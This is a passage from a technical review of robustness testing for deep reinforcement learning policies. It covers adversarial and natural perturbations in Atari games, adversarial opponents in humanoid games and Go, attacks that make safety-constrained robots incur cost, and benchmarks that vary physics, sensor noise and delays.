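Comparing this energy before and after a change shows which part of the spectrum the change affects. In Riverraid, the Carlini–Wagner attack added energy at high frequencies, and compression removed energy there. Changes in brightness, contrast and perspective reduced energy at low frequencies. Korkmaz's explanation is that training against high-frequency corruption leaves a policy more vulnerable in other parts of the spectrum.

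*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) provides some earlier support. Korkmaz computed very small image changes that altered a policy's preferred action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. The changes for SA-DDQN policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for standard policies. All the changes were smaller than 1/255, so they were within the limit used in SA-DDQN's training and still got past its defence.

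The explanation fits the result for SA-DDQN under blur in BankHeist, since a policy that ignores fine detail should lose little when blur removes it. It fits other results less well. RADIAL collapsed under the same blur, and compression, which also removes fine detail, had an impact of 0.960 on SA-DDQN in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong.

The premise is also questionable, because hardening covers small changes at all frequencies, not only high ones. It includes raising every pixel by one level, which is the lowest-frequency change possible. The account is therefore incomplete without a reason why protecting a policy against a one-level brightness change should weaken it against a five-level one. A direct test would be to harden policies against larger, slowly varying changes and see whether the weakness to brightness disappears.

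*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) measured how sharply a policy's preference for its chosen action responds to a tiny change in the input at each frame of an episode. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this sensitivity varied far more from frame to frame in hardened policies than in standard ones. A hardened policy might therefore be steady most of the time but fragile at a few moments, which could matter a great deal if those moments decide the game. The study does not compare scores under image changes, so the link to the 2023 result remains a conjecture.

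### Are the changes natural, and can people see them?

Korkmaz describes the changes as natural and imperceptible. Whether they are depends heavily on the contrast and brightness settings, which differ by game. In JamesBond, the contrast factor is 0.9 and the brightness offset is 20, so no pixel moves by more than 20 levels. In Riverraid, the factor is 2.4 and the offset is −275. If the software clips the result to the usual 0 to 255 range, every pixel darker than 115 turns black and every pixel brighter than 220 turns white. A badly adjusted display might do that, but a small change in lighting would not.

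Blur can also remove an important object while barely changing the image by a perceptual measure. In Pong, the blurred images had an LPIPS distance of only 0.035. A 3 × 3 median filter erases any isolated bright object of four pixels or fewer, because the object's pixels never make up a majority of the nine. If the ball is that small when the filter is applied, the filter deletes it, which any player would notice.

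Sun and colleagues make a similar objection to the geometric changes. They agree that small rotations and shifts are hard to see, but report that people can easily spot the three-degree rotation and the larger shift that Korkmaz used in Pong.

The visibility of a change matters most when someone is trying to hide an attack. It matters little for natural robustness, because a policy has to cope with a dirty lens or a crooked camera mount even when the problem is obvious. A more useful standard is whether a competent person could keep playing. By that standard, a tilted Pong screen is a fair test because the ball and paddles keep their relative positions, but a frame without a ball is not.

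The way the settings were selected is a more serious problem. Korkmaz's formal definition covers only changes that stay within a perceptual limit and cut the return below a chosen fraction of its normal value, so every change that qualifies is harmful by definition. Finding such changes in every game proves that they exist and are easy to find, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary change in brightness or camera angle would cause a failure.

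### What later tests found

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe* (Korkmaz, 2024) broadens the claim to say that standard policies are more robust under natural changes and also generalise better. This workshop paper summarises Korkmaz's earlier studies and reprints the 2023 curves, so it is not a replication.

In a 2022 result also included in the summary, Korkmaz computed perturbations on a standard policy and applied them to hardened SA-DDQN policies without access to the hardened network. In Pong, the perturbations had an impact of 1.0, compared with 0.019 for random Gaussian noise. In BankHeist, the impact was 0.758, compared with 0.061 for the noise. The hardened policies coped well with random noise, which is one natural change, but remained vulnerable to an attack computed on another policy.

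The closest thing to an independent re-test came in 2025, when Sun and colleagues repeated four of the changes in an appendix to a paper on their own attack. Their standard policy normally scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway. These are the scores under each change, so higher is better:

| Change | Pong: standard | Pong: SA-DQN | Freeway: standard | Freeway: SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
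| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

The hardened policy scored higher in five of the eight comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two. Under the brightness and contrast change in Pong, the impact on the hardened policy works out at 0.24, whereas Korkmaz found 1.0. The two teams may have applied the change at different strengths, which would show how much the ranking depends on strength. This re-test covers only one hardening method and two games, so it is even narrower than the original, but it is enough to reject a general rule that hardened policies do worse.

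The choice between raw scores and normalised impact can also reverse a ranking. In Freeway, the standard policy scored 26 points after the shift and the hardened one scored 24, but the standard policy may have lost a larger share of its normal score. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an unperturbed score of 30 for SA-DQN in this game. If Sun and colleagues' hardened policy performed similarly, it lost 20% of its normal score, while the standard policy lost 24%. The raw score matters to a user choosing which policy to run, but normalised impact is a better measure of sensitivity to the change.

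The 2023 claim is also limited because all the policies in its main comparison are deep Q-networks. Standard policies trained with other algorithms can behave quite differently, so "standard training" is not a single baseline. In BankHeist, the attack that cut a standard deep Q-network's score from 1,326 points to 30 barely affected a standard policy trained with another algorithm, A3C, whose score went from 1,109 to 1,103.

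Oikarinen and colleagues also applied RADIAL to a third algorithm, PPO, and tested it on ProcGen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. They trained on 200 levels and tested on the full range. Without any attack, the standard policy scored 26.09 on Fruitbot's test levels and the hardened policy scored 26.08. In CoinRun they scored 6.65 and 6.66. In Jumper the standard policy scored slightly higher, at 4.22 against 3.85. These results are evidence against the broad claim that hardened policies generalise worse, as is Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, in which some attack-trained policies do well under natural shift. They do not contradict the brightness test, because new levels change the layout more than the lighting.

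Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders had already found a similar trade-off in image classification in 2020. Adversarial training improved accuracy on attacked images but lowered it on naturally perturbed ones.

Sun and colleagues also tested a defence that repairs the policy's input without changing the policy. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, uses the preceding frames to reconstruct the current one. Trained only on clean frames, it raised the Pong score from −21 to 20 under blur and from −20 to 14.6 under a one-degree rotation. For larger changes, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on randomly rotated or shifted frames. The score was then 20 under a three-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. Training on the relevant kind of change evidently helps, but it also makes that change familiar, so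 the scores after fine-tuning are weak evidence of how the defence would handle changes its designers did not foresee.

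## What do attacks reveal that ordinary variation does not?

A policy can cope with sensor noise, random steering errors or clumsy opponents and still fail badly when an optimiser chooses the disturbance. Some failures need a long run of errors that all push the same way, which rarely happens by chance. Conversely, a policy that withstands pixel attacks can fail when the image is blurred or brightened.

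### Unsafe behaviour that raises the return

Liu and colleagues tested policies trained to earn reward while keeping cost within a budget of 5 per episode. They used three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") and two tasks. In Run, speeding and crossing a boundary incur cost. In Circle, the robot earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted zone.

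The researchers altered the robots' readings within a fixed limit, either at random or by attack. The two attacks rely on learned estimates of how much future cost or reward each action will bring. At each step, they look for the false observation that steers the policy towards actions with a high estimate. These are the average costs per episode:

| Task | No change | Random noise | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
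|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant, Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
| Ant, Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

Random noise alone pushed costs over budget in four of the six tasks, so a tester would not have needed an attack to find those policies unsafe. The case for attacks is stronger for the two ant policies, which stayed within budget under noise but had costs of 13 to 24 times the budget under attack.

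A car policy trained with random noise in the Run task was still vulnerable to attacks. Its cost was only 1.0 under that noise, but both attacks raised it to 184.

A higher return can hide the danger, as in the earlier example of the ant in Run. The maximum-reward attack also raised the return in three other tasks, such as from 561 to 625 for the car in Run. The attack was easier to notice in Circle, where the car's return fell from 447 to 296 and the drone's from 707 to 122. One likely reason is that the attack's estimates are based on the policy acting undisturbed after the current step, which is false when the attack continues.

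An attack designed to *lower* the return did not expose the safety problem. In the four tasks for which Liu and colleagues report it, the return fell sharply but the average cost never exceeded 1.2. This is the usual attack in work on games, and a tester who relied on it would have judged these policies safe.

Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much one false observation can raise the expected future cost:

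$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma\, C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L$ measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, $\epsilon$ is the size limit on the false reading, $C_m is the highest possible cost of one step, and $p_s$ is the highest chance that any single action leads straight into an unsafe state. They conclude from $p_s$ that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the formula gives it little support. With their discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.995, the second term in the brackets is $199\,C_m$ and the first is at most $C_m$, so making the policy smoother lowers the bound far more than keeping it farther from unsafe states.

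### Errors that all push the same way

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, compared random and learned disturbances in a racing simulator called TORCS. The driving policy sees camera images and chooses among nine combinations of steering and speed. After every ten of its actions, either a random choice or a trained adversary controls the car for one action. The simulator gives a "catastrophe reward" of −2.5 when the car is damaged or stuck, so totals closer to zero are better:

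| How the policy was trained | No disturbance | Random actions | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deep Q-network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| With random actions and a penalty on risk | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| With an adversary and a penalty on risk | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The penalty on risk steers the policy away from actions on which ten separate estimates of future reward disagree.

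Random actions revealed most of the standard policy's weakness, but they made the policy in the second row look safer than it was, since the adversary did five times as much damage to it. Pan and colleagues explain that a crash requires many deliberate steps in one direction. Suppose it takes five interventions in a row that steer right, and a third of the available actions steer right. Random choices will produce that run once in $3^5 = 243$ attempts, while an adversary can produce it every time.

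However, neither random actions nor sensor noise imitates a persistent fault such as misaligned wheels, because both are redrawn at each step. Part of the gap between the last two columns may therefore come from a poor choice of natural disturbance, and a test with persistent steering errors might have found some of the same crashes.

### Opponents that win by playing badly

An attack can also work through another agent, like the penalty-shoot-out opponent that won without standing up. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) measured this in another game between simulated humanoids, in which a runner must cross a line and a blocker must stop it. The runner had learned by playing against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained. The new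 blocker never stood up either, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The runner could therefore handle odd opponents that nobody had optimised against it, so strangeness alone does not explain the result. In the penalty shoot-out, however, random and limp opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so a tester could have found much of the weakness without an attack.

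Gleave and colleagues also used the attack to diagnose the failure, by replacing the runner's view of its opponent with a constant reading. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but lost to the normal blocker in 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

The method did not always work. In sumo wrestling, where a fallen player loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but two other victims did better against the adversary than against normal opponents. Training the runner further against the first blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a second adversary then tripped the runner and won at least as often as the first had.

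These humanoids were not especially skilled, so their weakness might have reflected poor play in general, but attacks also work against KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, which plays far better than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversary beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, even though the same adversary loses to human amateurs. The adversary leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudges, and then captures the group. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a human expert learned to do this without a computer. More search does not remove the flaw, since the attack can succeed even when KataGo uses ten million search steps per move.

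Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the flaw. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

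| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Program's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | 97% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The first two defences worked well against attacks that the program had already encountered. The final program from the nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary won 42% of games against it after training with only 26% of the computing power spent on the defence. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of that computing power, won 81% of games when the program used 512 search steps per move. It won only 4% when the program used 4,096 steps, so the defence had made attacks harder but not impossible.

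The transformer result suggests that the training method is a likely cause. All these programs learn mainly by playing themselves, so a program with a blind spot meets an opponent with the same blind spot, and neither learns to exploit it. Testing against more opponents of the same kind would miss the blind spot too, however many games the tester ran.

### Estimating the worst case one step at a time

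Oikarinen and colleagues give two reasons why nobody can compute a policy's true worst-case score exactly for a typical game. Finding the most harmful change to even a single frame is NP-hard, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. An adversary that can choose between two actions in each of 80 frames has $2^{80}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{24}$.

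Their Greedy Worst-Case Reward, the test on which a standard Pong policy scored −21, avoids both problems. It uses limits $\underline{Q}$ and $\overline{Q}$ on each action's value, as RADIAL training does, and lists an action as possible if

$$\overline{Q}(a) \ \ge\ \max_{b}\, \underline{Q}(b).$$

Suppose the network outputs values of 10 for "left", 8 for "stay" and 4 for "right", and a permitted change could move these values within the ranges 8–12, 7–9 and 2–5. The highest lower limit is 8, which "left" and "stay" can reach but "right" cannot. The test takes "stay", the lower-valued of the two, then repeats the calculation on the next frame. A game of 1,000 frames needs 1,000 such calculations instead of an exponential search.

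Hardened policies can fail this test too. In the game RoadRunner, an SA-DQN policy kept 44,300 of its 45,870 points under an attack that could change each pixel by one grey level. Its greedy worst-case score was zero. As in Pong, this is a warning rather than a demonstrated failure.

The greedy "worst-case" score can also be higher than the true minimum. For the RADIAL policy in RoadRunner, it was 45,770, slightly above the normal score of 44,495. The difference is within the statistical error, but a true minimum could not exceed the normal score.

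*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) defines a policy's safety margin as the largest disturbance $\epsilon$ for which no permitted sequence of false observations leads to an unsafe state within a set time. Its method computes a guaranteed lower bound on this margin, so the result, unlike a greedy score, can err only on the cautious side. The method requires a simulator that can replay any action from any state.

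### Misplaced onions and stale readings

Most of these attacks require control of an opponent or constant access to the policy's inputs. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies changes that a careless colleague could make. The policies play Overcooked, a game in which two characters cook and serve soup. Before each episode, the tester makes at most three small changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. These changes do not directly stop the characters from working.

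Placing objects at random cut the average scores of policies trained only in the standard kitchens by 74% to 96% across six layouts. Placements chosen by an attack cut them by 88% to 99%. In one layout, the score fell from 400 to 36 with random placement and to 5 with the attack. Optimising the placement added little because almost any unfamiliar object caused a failure.

The attack became more informative after Wang and Liu trained the policies on altered kitchens. In the layout with the highest normal scores, the policies then scored 365 under random placement, up from 24 before that training, but 248 under chosen placement. Testing only with random placement would have missed about a third of the remaining loss.

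Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, tested attacks on observations on a larger scale. They ran six policies with three attacks or none, and with seven defences that filter the observations or none, for 192 combinations. Their score averages the return over attack strengths from 0 to 0.05 and divides it by the normal return, so 1 means no loss. In a moon-landing game, the most harmful attack reduced an undefended policy's score to 0.59. The same attacks had almost no effect in a highway-driving task, where undefended policies scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

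Some defences did more harm than the attacks. All three attacks left one highway policy's score at 1.00, but a defence that replaces suspicious readings with the last reading it judged clean lowered the score to about 0.16. Averaging the last three readings instead lowered it to about 0.54, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that such smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance".

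The failed defences were, in effect, an accidental test of natural robustness. They produced stale or averaged readings, much like the output of a slow sensor, and these badly hurt a policy that the attacks could not harm. Mohan and colleagues also report a highway policy that scored exactly 1.000 in every combination, but this does not show that the policy is robust, because one that ignored its observations would get the same score.

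### Where there is an adversary, and where there is not

An adversary is a realistic concern when someone gains from the policy's failure and can influence what it observes. Competitive games are the clearest case. Gleave and colleagues also mention trading, where a rival can place orders that appear in the policy's data feed, and driving, where other road users can change what a car's camera sees. These attackers must act through the shared environment and cannot rewrite other people's orders or alter chosen pixels, so tests with adversarial opponents fit these settings better than pixel attacks do. Developers of safety-critical systems also tend to freeze a policy once they have validated it, which gives an attacker a fixed target to practise on.

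The attacks on Liu and colleagues' robots require much more access, because the attacker must rewrite the sensor readings at every step. Someone with that much control over a warehouse robot could often command its motors directly. For a robot in a locked building, such attacks are more useful for finding faults than for measuring a security threat. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial events are rare, and that safety matters more than efficiency when they occur. If so, testers should report cost or crashes before return.

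Gleave and colleagues recommend adversarial opponents for finding unexpected failures, even where nobody is hostile. Finding a failure this way is most useful if the disturbance that caused it could also arise by accident. An onion could end up on the wrong counter by accident, but false readings tailored to every step of an ant's run probably would not occur that way.

Random tests need little computation, so it also makes sense to run them first. They would have exposed failures in the untrained kitchen policies and four of Liu and colleagues' six robot policies without any optimisation. Attacks revealed the most about policies that had already passed random tests, such as the ants, the noise-trained car and the runner that beat random blockers.

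## How do benchmarks vary the physics, sensors and timing of a task?

A random test can reveal a weakness only if its designers included a change that triggers it. Since 2017, tests have expanded from moving one bridge in a toy environment to trying hundreds of settings of gravity, friction, motor strength, sensor noise and delay. The timing of a change matters as well as its size, because a motor that is weak from the start poses a different problem from one that weakens as it heats up.

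### From one moved bridge to ranges of physics

In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, the bridge moves by one cell between training and testing, and nothing else changes. The agent loses one point per step, gains 50 for reaching the goal and has at most 100 steps. After a million training steps, two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged test returns of −72.5 and −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, for a return of −100.

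The agent could have avoided this failure, because its observation shows every cell of the grid, including the lava. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent could cope either by checking where the lava is and steering around it, or by learning on the training layout to stay as far from the lava as it can, which leaves a margin if the lake shifts.

Testing a policy on a single altered layout can show that it has memorised its route, but a policy that passes may still fail under larger shifts. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) instead varies physical parameters, such as a robot's motor power, density and friction, over ranges of values. Each task has three versions. The first keeps every parameter at its default, the second draws parameters from a range around the default, and the third draws them from outside that range.

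Suppose the default friction is 0.8 and a policy trains on values from 0.6 to 1.0. Testing it within that range measures *interpolation*, because it has practised on similar floors, while testing it at 0.5 or 1.1 measures *extrapolation*. When the two are reported separately, a developer cannot present success in familiar conditions as evidence about unfamiliar ones. Packer and colleagues found that standard algorithms generally performed better than two methods designed for generalisation.

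### Delays, faulty sensors and drift

Changing only the friction or mass still leaves the robot with perfect sensors and motors that respond instantly. In 2020, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues introduced the Real-World RL suite, which adds practical difficulties to simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or walking. Users can delay observations, actions or rewards, add noise, and make sensors drop out or stick at one value. They can also change physical parameters between episodes, and choose whether a parameter drifts steadily, cycles, wanders at random or jumps.

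These difficulties can occur together, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that combining even mild versions of several sharply reduced performance. They mostly trained and evaluated each algorithm under the same difficulties, so the result shows how well algorithms learn under those conditions. It does not show how a policy trained without the difficulties would perform when they appear.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues introduced RRLS, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, in 2024. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standardising tests on six simulated robots with uncertain physical parameters and external forces. Users can report the average return across the parameter settings or the lowest. The lowest return is a worst-case result, even though every setting is an ordinary combination of masses or frictions.

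### Three disruptors and four modes

Gu and colleagues knew of no benchmark other than RRLS that researchers had designed specifically for robustness, and RRLS altered only the environment. Their Robust-Gymnasium, published in 2025, can alter any part of the loop between a policy and its task. It does so through three "disruptors", which act in this order:

$$\tilde s_t = D_s(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s_t), \qquad \tilde a_t = D_a(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P_t(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde a_t).$$

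The observation disruptor $D_s$ replaces the true state $s_t$ with a false one, which the policy uses to choose its action. It can also falsify the reward that the agent receives. The action disruptor $D_a$ alters the command before it reaches the motors. The environment disruptor sets the physics $P_t$, which may differ from the nominal physics and may change over time.

The user then picks one of four modes:

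| Mode | Where it applies | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | All three disruptors | Noise on every sensor reading |
| Adversarial disturbance | All three disruptors | A language model rewrites the readings |
| Internal dynamic shift | Environment only | The robot's torso is longer than in training |
| External disturbance | Environment only | Wind, or a second robot arm that gets in the way |

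The modes overlap because the first two describe how the tester chooses a change and the last two describe what changes. For example, a torso length drawn at random fits both the first and third modes.

The benchmark has more than sixty tasks in eleven sets, including running robots, mazes, robot hands, a kitchen and teams of agents that control one body together, but it does not vary the physics in all of them. Gu and colleagues list examples with altered dynamics for the standard running and hopping robots, but their examples for the robot hands, the Fetch arm and the multi-agent tasks alter only observations, actions and rewards.

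Disturbances can occur at every step, once per episode or at intervals. A more important choice is whether they also occur during training. Gu and colleagues call the setting *in-training* if the disturbance is present in both training and testing, and *post-training* if it appears only in testing. They compared the two on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, using the training algorithm PPO and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to observations or actions. Returns fell as the noise grew, and fell especially fast when the policy had been trained without noise.

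Another experiment changed the physics from one episode to the next. For a four-legged robot called Ant, gravity in episode $i$ was

$$g_i = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i)\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

which moves between one and two times Earth's gravity and repeats about every 13 episodes. The wind varied too. OMPO, a method intended for changing dynamics, did much worse than under constant, undisturbed conditions. It also struggled with a hopping robot whose torso and foot grew and shrank between episodes.

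Gu and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in non-stationary environments, but gravity in the Ant experiment both varied and averaged one and a half times its normal value. The robot might do worse simply because it is heavier. Comparing these results with the benchmark's constant-gravity setting of 14.715 would separate the two effects.

The researchers tested two safety-constrained algorithms on a two-legged walker, adding noise to the actions or to the cost signal. CRPO's performance deteriorated quickly, but PCRPO did better with the noise than without it, so the researchers suggested that some disturbance during training may help. That is plausible, but they used only three training runs per setting in single-agent tasks, so the improvement could be chance. When they disturbed the robot's observations instead, both algorithms earned less reward.

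The language-model adversary receives the robot's current state and reward, along with instructions to alter the state slightly. On Ant, it lowered PPO's return more than random noise drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 did. The return fell further when the adversary intervened every 100 steps than every 500. The random noise is always positive and averages 0.5, so every sensor always reads too high, by a varying amount. This is closer to a badly calibrated sensor than to ordinary noise.

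Gu and colleagues call even Gaussian noise an "attack", but on their proposed difficulty scale they rate random disturbances as "easy" and adversarial ones as "hard". This ordering did not hold in the circling-car task of Liu and colleagues.

### A full specification for each condition

A description such as "Hopper with sensor noise of 0.1" leaves a lot open. The error might change at every step or last all day, and 0.1 might be an absolute size or a fraction of the sensor's usual spread. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues remove this ambiguity by describing each test condition with seven fields. Here they are for one of the conditions on Hopper, the one-legged robot:

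| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the change enters | Physics |
| Factor | The quantity that changes | Gravity |
| Mode | How the tester produces the change | Parametric: multiply by a chosen number |
| Magnitude | Distance from nominal | 0.6 times normal |
| Resampling rule | When the value may change | Fixed |
| Schedule | How the size varies within an episode | None |
| Seed | The starting point for any random draws | Recorded, so that others can repeat the test |

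The source is one of the six points of entry described earlier. The benchmark offers five modes: parametric changes, random draws, policy-dependent perturbations, changes that vary over time, and combinations.

The resampling rule and schedule make a large difference. Chen and colleagues change the strength of Hopper's motors in three ways. In the first, the motors have 80% of their normal strength throughout. In the second, their strength declines steadily from 100% to 80% over the 1,000 steps of an episode, as an overheating motor's might. In the third, it cycles between 80% and 120% every 500 steps. The minimum is 80% in all three, but the average over a full episode is 80%, 90% and 100% respectively. A robot that falls at step 300 of the steady decline has never had less than 94% of its strength.

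Hopper's policy acts every 8 milliseconds, and a sensor delay may be shorter than that. The simulator therefore keeps a timestamped history of readings and estimates the value at the exact earlier moment, so that a delay of 3 milliseconds does not round to zero. To simulate late commands, it stores each action and executes it one or more steps later. It can also vary how long each command stays in force, which imitates a computer that doesn't always finish its calculations on time.

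These delays are the same for every policy, although in a real robot part of the delay is the time the policy takes to choose an action. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) compares a controller that plans ahead at each step with a small network trained to imitate it. On one group of simulated tasks, the planner took about 17 times as long per decision. Goh and colleagues note that the situation may have changed by the time a slow planner's action takes effect. A test that gives both controllers the same fixed delay would miss this disadvantage.

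### Hopper under altered gravity

The gravity test on Hopper shows how the parts fit together. Chen and colleagues test eight values and group them into four severity levels, Q1 to Q4, by distance from normal. The last column below is a simple calculation of what each value does to a jump. A body that leaves the ground at speed $v$ and lands at the same height stays in the air for $2v/g$ seconds, so a take-off at 1 metre per second gives the policy this many decisions before landing:

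| Level | Gravity, times normal | Gravity (m/s²) | Decisions in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1.0 | 9.8 | 25 |
| Q1 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 8.8 and 10.8 | 28 and 23 |
| Q2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 7.8 and 11.8 | 32 and 21 |
| Q3 | 0.7 and 1.3 | 6.9 and 12.8 | 36 and 20 |
| Q4 | 0.6 and 1.4 | 5.9 and 13.7 | 42 and 18 |

At Q4, a policy that swings its leg forward on the usual schedule has the leg ready far too early in weak gravity and too late in strong gravity. Its 11-number observation doesn't include gravity, so it must react to gravity's effects, such as falling more slowly than usual.

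The researchers train a policy, freeze it and run it for 20 episodes at each gravity value. They do this with five separately trained policies, for a total of 800 episodes per training method for gravity alone. All methods face the same settings. The score for each level averages results from weak and strong gravity, so a middling Q4 score could come from a robot that copes well with weak gravity but falls over immediately in strong gravity.

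The main grid has 220 such settings, half for *online* methods, which learn by interacting with the simulator, and half for *offline* methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. They cover several robots, a maze, a racing car and a moon lander. Of the 220 settings, 212 change the physics, for example the robot's body, motor strength, friction or wind. The other eight oppose or rotate the policy's actions. The grid contains no sensor noise or delays, so a high average is evidence only about physics.

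A smaller grid of 44 settings, all on Hopper, varies noise and delay. The sensor delays go up to 16 milliseconds, the interval covered by two of the agent's decisions. A final group of nine settings, which includes the combined changes, brings the total to 273.

The severity levels make results easier to summarise, but the same label can mean different things in different tasks. For a robot arm called Fetch, motors at 10% of normal strength count as Q3 and motors at 200% count as Q4. This is because distance from normal is measured by subtraction, which gives 90 points for 10% and 100 points for 200%. Measured as a ratio, cutting the strength to a tenth is a much larger change than doubling it, and most engineers would worry more about the weaker motor.

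The levels also don't always follow distance from the normal value. In the car-racing task, friction at 1.2 times normal is in Q2 and friction at 0.8 times normal is in Q3, although both are 0.2 away. The levels for opposed and rotated actions have no common scale. Pushing directly against the policy's chosen action is in Q1 of the online grid and Q4 of the offline one. A curve from Q1 to Q4 is therefore easiest to interpret for one factor on one robot, as in the gravity example.

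### Small errors at the keyboard

Most of these tasks involve walking, driving or moving a single arm. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues applied similar disturbances to piano playing, in which one to five simulated hands must press the right keys at the right times. They varied observations, actions, rewards, gravity, the friction between fingertips and keys, and the starting position of each hand. They applied each change in three forms (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a constant offset) and at three strengths.

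When PPO played *Clair de Lune* with two hands, disturbed actions and displaced hands reduced its performance most, while changes to gravity and friction had less effect. The ranges tested may explain part of this difference, because the largest hand offset is harder to handle than the largest gravity change. The gravity disturbances have nominal sizes of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second squared, or about 5%, 10% and 15% of normal gravity. The largest hand offset is 50 millimetres. A white piano key is a little over 23 millimetres wide, so an offset of that size along the keyboard would start the hand about two keys from its usual place.

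Gaussian and uniform noise at the same level are not directly comparable either. A level of 0.10 means a standard deviation of 0.10 for Gaussian noise, but a range from −0.10 to 0.10 for uniform noise, which gives a standard deviation of only $0.10/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.058. A policy may therefore do better under uniform noise only because that noise is weaker. The same mismatch affects two of the sensor-noise settings that Chen and colleagues use on Hopper. For disturbed rewards, however, they widened the uniform range to ±0.866 so that the standard deviation matched the Gaussian version's 0.5.

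In another piano experiment, two agents, each controlling two hands, played Chopin's *Winter Wind* with Gaussian noise of 0.05 on their observations. Their reward stayed close to normal, but their F1 score, which falls when they press wrong keys or miss right ones, dropped from about 0.29 to 0.15. The reward also gives credit for moving fingertips towards the correct keys, so a near miss can earn reward without producing the right note. In any task with this kind of partial credit, the return can hide a serious decline, so testers also need a direct measure of success.

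### Are the test conditions new to the policy?

Chen and colleagues normally train on the nominal task and introduce the changes afterwards, but some methods expose the agent to similar changes during training. Standard training on Hopper uses only normal gravity, so all eight test values are new to the agent. Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training, drawing gravity from between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. The Q1 test values are at the edge of that range, so only Q2 to Q4 are clearly outside it.

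The difference is larger for the G1 humanoid. Three of the five training methods vary friction, mass, delay and other factors over wide ranges during training, and the other two train on the nominal task. Of the 31 test conditions, two are nominal, six are inside the training ranges, 18 are on their boundary and only five are beyond them. A good result for the three methods is therefore mostly evidence of interpolation. For a robot arm that opens a drawer, 14 of the 16 conditions are outside the training ranges, so that task is a stronger test of extrapolation.

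It is legitimate to train an agent on the kinds of conditions it will be tested on. An engineer who knows that a robot will walk on wet floors should train it on wet floors, and a test on similar floors then estimates how well it will do. For conditions that nobody foresaw, a test on conditions left out of training is more useful. Reports should make clear which kind of test produced each result, which is impossible if results from both are averaged into one score.

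Once a benchmark publishes its grid of settings, researchers can adjust a method until it scores well on them, even if the policy never trains on them. Leike and colleagues raised this concern about their own suite in 2017, when they wrote that agents which "overfit" to it would not constitute progress. To remedy this, organisers could keep the evaluation settings private and draw new ones for each round.

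### Who sets the ranges, and from what evidence?

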